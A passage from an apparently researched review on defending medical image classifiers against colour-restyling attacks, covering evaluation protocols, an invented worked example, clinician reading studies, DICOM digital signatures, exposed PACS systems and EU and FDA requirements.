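1. Accuracy on unaltered images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. This shows what the defence costs patients whose images nobody has attacked.
2. Accuracy on unaltered images from hospitals that supplied no training data.
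3. Accuracy under random restyling, with styles that the developer did not use in training.
4. Accuracy under the worst style that a search against the classifier can find within a stated budget.
5. Accuracy against an attacker with the same budget who knows the whole defence, including any cleaning step, detector and threshold.
6. A blinded reading by clinicians, to confirm that the altered images still support the original diagnosis.

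The developer should state the budget in units that another laboratory can reproduce, such as degrees of dye hue, a range of colour temperatures or a factor for the channel statistics. A budget described only as "realistic colours" is too vague. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that every study also state what the attacker wants, knows and can change. They wrote in 2021 that no published medical study had done so explicitly.

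Tests 3, 4 and 5 should use the same images and the same budget, so that their results can be compared. A search for the worst style should do more damage than random styles, and an attacker who knows the defence should do at least as much damage as one who doesn't. If the results don't follow this order, the search is probably faulty. Ghamizi and colleagues ran into such a problem when they raised the noise budget from half a grey level to four. Accuracy on the most probable disease rose from 3.84% to 8.06%, although the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. They suspected that 25 search steps were too few.

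Random restyling also separates the effect of an unfamiliar style from the effect of choosing that style deliberately. Bortsova and colleagues used a similar control for noise, scrambling the positions of the attacker's pixel changes to preserve their size but destroy their pattern. In one attack on retinal photographs, the pattern caused nearly all the damage. The original attack reduced the average AUROC from 0.86 to 0.44, while the scrambled version reduced it only to 0.85.

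For a system with a detector, the developer should report how many attacked images were diagnosed correctly, how many were sent to a clinician and how many were misdiagnosed without being sent to one, rather than a single accuracy figure. The last number matters most for safety, but a defence could reduce it to zero by sending every image to a clinician. For a purifier that adds random noise, the developer should test each image several times, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

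### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester compares two defences on 1,000 tissue images, 100 of which show cancer. The tester gives every image the same ten styles, and clinicians have confirmed that none of the styles changes the diagnosis. An image counts as safe only if the classifier is right in all ten styles, and the safe share is the proportion of images that are safe.

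With defence A, the classifier mislabels 80 of the cancer images and 360 of the others in exactly one style each. With defence B, it mislabels 15 of the cancer images in eight styles each and 90 of the others in five.

| | A, average accuracy | A, safe share | B, average accuracy | B, safe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 92% | 20% | 88% | 85% |
| No cancer | 96% | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| All images | 95.6% | 56% | 94.3% | 89.5% |

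Defence A is more accurate on average, with 440 errors in 10,000 classifications compared with 570 for B. But A's errors are spread over many images, so an attacker who can find the right style for each image could hide 80 of the 100 cancers from A and only 15 from B. Anyone who compared the defences by average accuracy alone would choose A, which is the weaker defence against this attacker.

The share of images classified correctly under all ten styles is still an upper limit on robustness, because an eleventh style might cause the classifier to misclassify some of them. Searching for the worst style usually lowers the share further.

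### Missed disease, false alarms and separate sites

In the example, the classifier can either miss a cancer or raise a false alarm on an image without one. A missed cancer can delay treatment until the disease has spread, and if the software reads the image alone, nobody may look at it again. A false alarm leads to worry, further scans and perhaps a biopsy, but these tests usually correct the error. Most hospitals would therefore accept several false alarms to avoid one missed cancer.

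False alarms still matter in an attack, because a fraudulent provider would want to cause them, while a fraudulent insurer would want the classifier to miss disease. A defence can be strong against one type of error and weak against the other, so a study should report the false-alarm and missed-disease rates separately.

Classifiers that look for many diseases can mistake one for another. Ghamizi and colleagues consider this less harmful when the two diseases need similar treatment or often occur together. They proposed a risk score that rises when an attack makes the network predict diseases that rarely accompany the original one. None of the usual error measures correlated with this score, so a low error rate doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are mild.

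Separate results for each disease also stop common findings from hiding poor results on rare ones. In the example, defence A has a safe share of only 20% for cancer, but 56% overall because nine in ten images show no cancer. Separate results matter even more for style attacks, since recolouring is likely to affect diseases that clinicians recognise by colour more than those they recognise by outline.

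In the chest X-ray comparison, the NIH network averaged 17.2% accuracy under attack over its three test collections, and the MIMIC network averaged 10.5%. But a hospital whose images resemble PadChest would do better with the MIMIC network, which was about five times as accurate as the NIH network under attack on that collection.

Splitting the results by disease and site leaves few images in each group. If all 20 melanoma images from one clinic are safe, up to about 14% of that clinic's melanomas could still be unsafe at 95% confidence, because 0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05. The study should report the number of images and a confidence interval next to each percentage.

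### Would a clinician still give the same diagnosis?

An image-similarity score can't replace a clinician. The score averages over the whole image, so it may hardly change when restyling removes a small sign of disease, and it may drop sharply when restyling adds a harmless colour cast. Bortsova and colleagues note that there is no accepted threshold for calling a change imperceptible. They judged the visibility of their own noise by eye, but recommended a blinded study with medical experts.

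Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, included clinicians in their evaluation. Their attack rebuilds the X-ray with an image generator instead of adding noise, so it is closer to style transfer than a pixel attack is, though not the same. The altered images had an average structural similarity of 0.908 to the originals. Clinicians' interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images when the classifier was detecting only atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and for 73.8% when it was detecting 15 diseases.

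In the second case, clinicians therefore read about one in four altered images differently. Some of these images may no longer have shown the original disease, so the classifier's new answer may have been reasonable. Other differences may be ordinary disagreement, because chest X-rays are hard to read. Ghamizi and colleagues cite an old estimate that radiologists made errors on 32% of abnormal X-rays.

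A good reading study can separate the two explanations. Clinicians should see original and altered images in random order, without knowing which are altered or what the classifier predicted, and should wait several weeks before seeing another version of the same image. They should also read some unaltered images twice. If they change their diagnosis for 26% of the altered images and 24% of the repeated originals, the alteration probably made little difference. If they change it for 26% of the altered images but only 3% of the repeated originals, the alteration changed what many of the images show.

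The clinicians should read the images that the worst-style search produced, because the search may have found styles that hide the disease even if a random sample of restyled images looks harmless. If the restyling often changes the clinicians' diagnosis, the budget is too large, and the developer should reduce it and repeat tests 3 to 5.

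## Protecting the image file between scanner and classifier

The defences described so far act only after an altered image reaches the classifier. A hospital can also protect the image file, so that nobody can alter it on the way or, if someone does, the classifier's computer rejects it. These methods come from computer security. Nobody seems to have tested them against a style attack on a medical classifier, so the evidence for them comes from cryptography, technical standards and scans of the internet.

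### From the scanner to the classifier

Most scanners produce files in DICOM, the international standard for storing and sending medical images. A DICOM file holds the pixels and a header with details such as the patient's name and the machine that made the scan. The scanner sends the file over the hospital's network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a central archive from which doctors open images at their workstations. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* lists computer-aided diagnosis among the tools that process images further along this path. An image that goes through the archive therefore crosses the network at least twice before a classifier analyses it, and may be stored for years in between.

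Levy and colleagues describe three ways into this system: the internet, the hospital's wireless network and physical access to the equipment. The point of entry determines which images an attacker can change. Access to one scanner exposes that machine's images, and access to a doctor's workstation exposes the scans that doctor reads. An attacker on the network behind the scanners can reach all new scans, and one with access to the archive can reach old scans as well.

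The DICOM network protocol provides little protection by itself. Each machine is identified by a name sent unencrypted, so anyone who sees the name can copy it. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, explain that if an archive doesn't check who may store files, an attacker can add false records or replace existing ones. In January 2026 they scanned the internet and, after discarding 39% of the apparent DICOM systems as decoys or other false positives, found 3,979 that used no encryption and accepted connections without a login. For ethical reasons they sent only a harmless test command, so the figure doesn't show how many systems would have accepted an altered image. Warning the operators brought only a modest improvement.

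*Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar scan from October 2025. Of 9,141 DICOM access points, only 410 (4.5%) responded over TLS, the usual encryption for network connections, and 1,780 gave strangers access to patient records. Some of these may be decoys too.

Both scans cover only systems visible from the internet. Most archives should be behind a firewall, but *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) warns against treating the hospital's internal network as safe. Encryption such as TLS protects a file only while it is being sent. An attacker inside the archive can still change it, so the file itself needs protection.

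### How a digital signature works

A scanner that signs its images has two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone who needs to check its images. The procedure has four steps:

1. The scanner computes a hash of the image data, a number of fixed length that depends on every bit of the input. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash has 256 bits, however large the image is.
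2. The scanner combines the hash with its private key to produce the signature. It stores this in the file's header with a certificate, which names the owner of the public key.
3. Before analysis, the computer that runs the classifier (the host) computes the hash of the file it has received.
4. The host uses the public key to recover the original hash from the signature. If the two hashes match, it passes the image to the classifier.

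In RSA, the signature method in current DICOM profiles, the central calculations are

signature = hash^d mod n

recovered hash = signature^e mod n

where d is the private key, n and e form the public key, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. A toy example has n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. If the hash is 4, the scanner computes 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. The host computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the image passes. If someone restyles the image and its hash becomes 9, the signature still gives 4 and the host rejects the file. Anyone could work out d from such small numbers, but a real n has hundreds of digits, and there is no known practical way to do this on an ordinary computer.

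This check stops a restyled file as reliably as one with added noise because the hashes must match exactly. An image fails the check whether one pixel has changed by one grey level or the whole slide has been turned pink, so an attacker can't evade it by keeping the change small or making the result look natural. With SHA-256, the chance that an altered image has the same hash is about 1 in 10^77. Knowing how the defence works doesn't help an attacker who lacks the private key.

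### What DICOM provides and how much of it hospitals use

DICOM has included digital signatures since 2001. The current edition of its security rules, DICOM (2026), defines the basic method and leaves each site to decide how to issue and check certificates. The "Creator" signature described in DICOM (2024) lets a recipient verify that the pixels have not changed since the scanner created the image, but a machine that supports this signature does not have to use it. DICOM also lets the technician or doctor who approves the image sign it, either after logging in or with a smart card.

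Some of the standard's cryptography is out of date. The current profile still permits the hash method MD5, although researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. An attacker who controls an image before it is signed could create such a pair, have the harmless version signed and later swap in the other. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues in the standard's security group, would exclude MD5 and SHA-1 from its new profiles and require RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. It would also replace a certificate format that most issuers no longer support, but signing would remain optional.

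Software for signing already exists. OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference* documents support for the Creator signature in DCMTK, a free toolkit that was the most common DICOM software in the scan by Yaben and colleagues. The main gap is in scanners, very few of which could sign images when Eichelberg and colleagues reported on them in 2020. Few hospitals requested signatures because most of their other machines didn't support them, so manufacturers had little reason to offer the feature. *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, an undated trade article in Diagnostic Imaging, also blames manufacturers for not implementing the standard's security features.

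No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted how many scanners sign their images or how many hospitals check the signatures. Brüggemann and colleagues confirm that the standard still doesn't require vendors or operators to use its security features, so routine use is probably rare.

DICOM signatures are harder to use with tissue slides. *Bridging Gaps in Standards for the Secondary Use of Health Data* describes the adoption of DICOM in digital pathology as incomplete, and Blattgerste, Legnar and Weis (2025) report in *Digital, DICOM, Diagnostik* that manufacturers' own slide formats work poorly with a PACS. A laboratory that uses such a format can't rely on DICOM signatures until it converts the file, and a signature added then won't reveal earlier changes to the image.

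### Alterations that a signature misses

A signature shows only that the data has not changed since signing. If someone manipulates the stain on a glass slide, the scanner will sign an accurate picture of a manipulated slide. If a patient edits a photograph of a mole before uploading it, any signature the hospital adds on arrival will cover the edited picture.

For scanners that can't sign images, Eichelberg and colleagues describe a proposal to connect a small computer to the scanner that signs each image and forwards it to the archive. The signature can't reveal changes made between the scanner and that computer, so the hospital has to protect this connection separately.

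An attacker can also delete the signature, making the altered file look like one from a scanner that never signs. The host must then refuse unsigned images or send them to a clinician, which is impractical while most of a hospital's scanners don't sign. A watermark, a faint pattern hidden in the pixels, is harder to remove. But watermarks degrade the image, no standard for them exists, and Eichelberg and colleagues warn that a CNN might learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease.

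Someone who steals a scanner's private key can sign restyled images as if they came from that scanner. The hospital can revoke the certificate once it discovers the theft, but it must then decide which earlier images to trust. Timestamps from an independent service help, because they show which signatures existed before the theft. Signatures also expire, typically after a few years. This matters little for a classifier that analyses a scan on the day it is made, but it could be a problem in a later fraud case. Eichelberg and colleagues consider it impractical to re-sign a large archive, and in 2020 they found no accepted standard for renewing certificates automatically across a PACS.

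A valid signature may not cover everything that matters. The minimum list for the scanner's signature in the draft by Zhang and colleagues includes the pixels and the examination's identifiers, but not the patient's name. An attacker could therefore put the wrong name on a genuine scan without breaking a signature that covers only this minimum. To prevent this, the scanner can sign the name as well, or the host can compare the examination's identifier with the hospital's records.

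Signatures don't protect a classifier against domain shift. The Utrecht slides on which the Nijmegen classifier performed badly were unaltered, and would have passed the check if the laboratory had signed them. But a signature can help a department interpret an alarm from a detector, since detectors often can't distinguish an attack from a new scanner. If the signature is valid and the key is secure, the department can look for the cause in the scanner or the laboratory first.

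### Honest changes after signing

Hospitals also change image files for good reasons, and the signature check can't distinguish these changes from an attack. Lossy compression and stain normalisation, for example, change pixel values. Zhang and colleagues note that some compressed formats allow software to split the same pixel data into fragments in different ways, which can invalidate a signature even if the picture stays the same.

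The simplest solution is for the host to verify the original slide's signature and then normalise the colours itself. The normalised image then needs no second signature, provided nobody can alter it inside the host before classification.

If another machine processes the image, that machine should verify the scanner's signature, make the change and sign the result with its own key. The host then has to trust this machine as well as the scanner, because an attacker who takes over the machine can sign restyled images. If the hospital keeps the signed original, it can repeat the processing and compare the results when it suspects tampering.

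### Network security first, or both

Levy and colleagues argue that hospitals should prioritise network security and signatures over defences in the model. In many other uses of machine learning, the attacker supplies the input, such as malware written to fool a detector. A hospital makes its own scans and controls them from creation to analysis, so it can keep attackers away from the images and check each file. Defences in the model still let an attacker work out how changes to the image affect the output, and informed attackers got past all five that Levy and colleagues tested. They advise PACS administrators to encrypt network traffic, update systems regularly and verify signatures on every machine that analyses images.

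Their order of priorities makes sense for images that one hospital both makes and analyses. But they describe the PACS as a closed system, and internet scans show that many aren't. Their argument also applies less well to photographs from patients and files from clinics whose signatures the hospital can't verify. A signature also wouldn't stop an employee who can alter images before the scanner signs them.

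These gaps are the main reason to keep defences in the model as well. Bortsova and colleagues consider all such defences only partly effective, but expect the best to make attacks harder. They recommend combining several, along with measures that make the classifier harder to imitate. Eichelberg and colleagues similarly argue for layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system. Training on varied styles can also improve accuracy on unaltered images from a new hospital. Purification is harder to justify alongside signatures, because they leave fewer attacks for it to stop.

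### What the law requires of manufacturers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an independent conformity assessment, as most diagnostic software does. The article explicitly covers inputs designed to make a model err, and manufacturers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

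The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. But the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to take information security into account when they develop software.

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of connected devices to plan for newly discovered vulnerabilities, provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list its software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to meet these duties in its nonbinding guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025). The guidance recommends that devices verify that incoming data has not changed in transit or storage, which a signature check can do. A January 2025 FDA draft on AI-enabled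 devices names inputs crafted to cause a wrong classification as a risk that manufacturers should consider.

Neither the EU article nor the FDA guidance prescribes DICOM signatures or a test with restyled images. A manufacturer can choose its own measures but has to justify them to the body that assesses the device.
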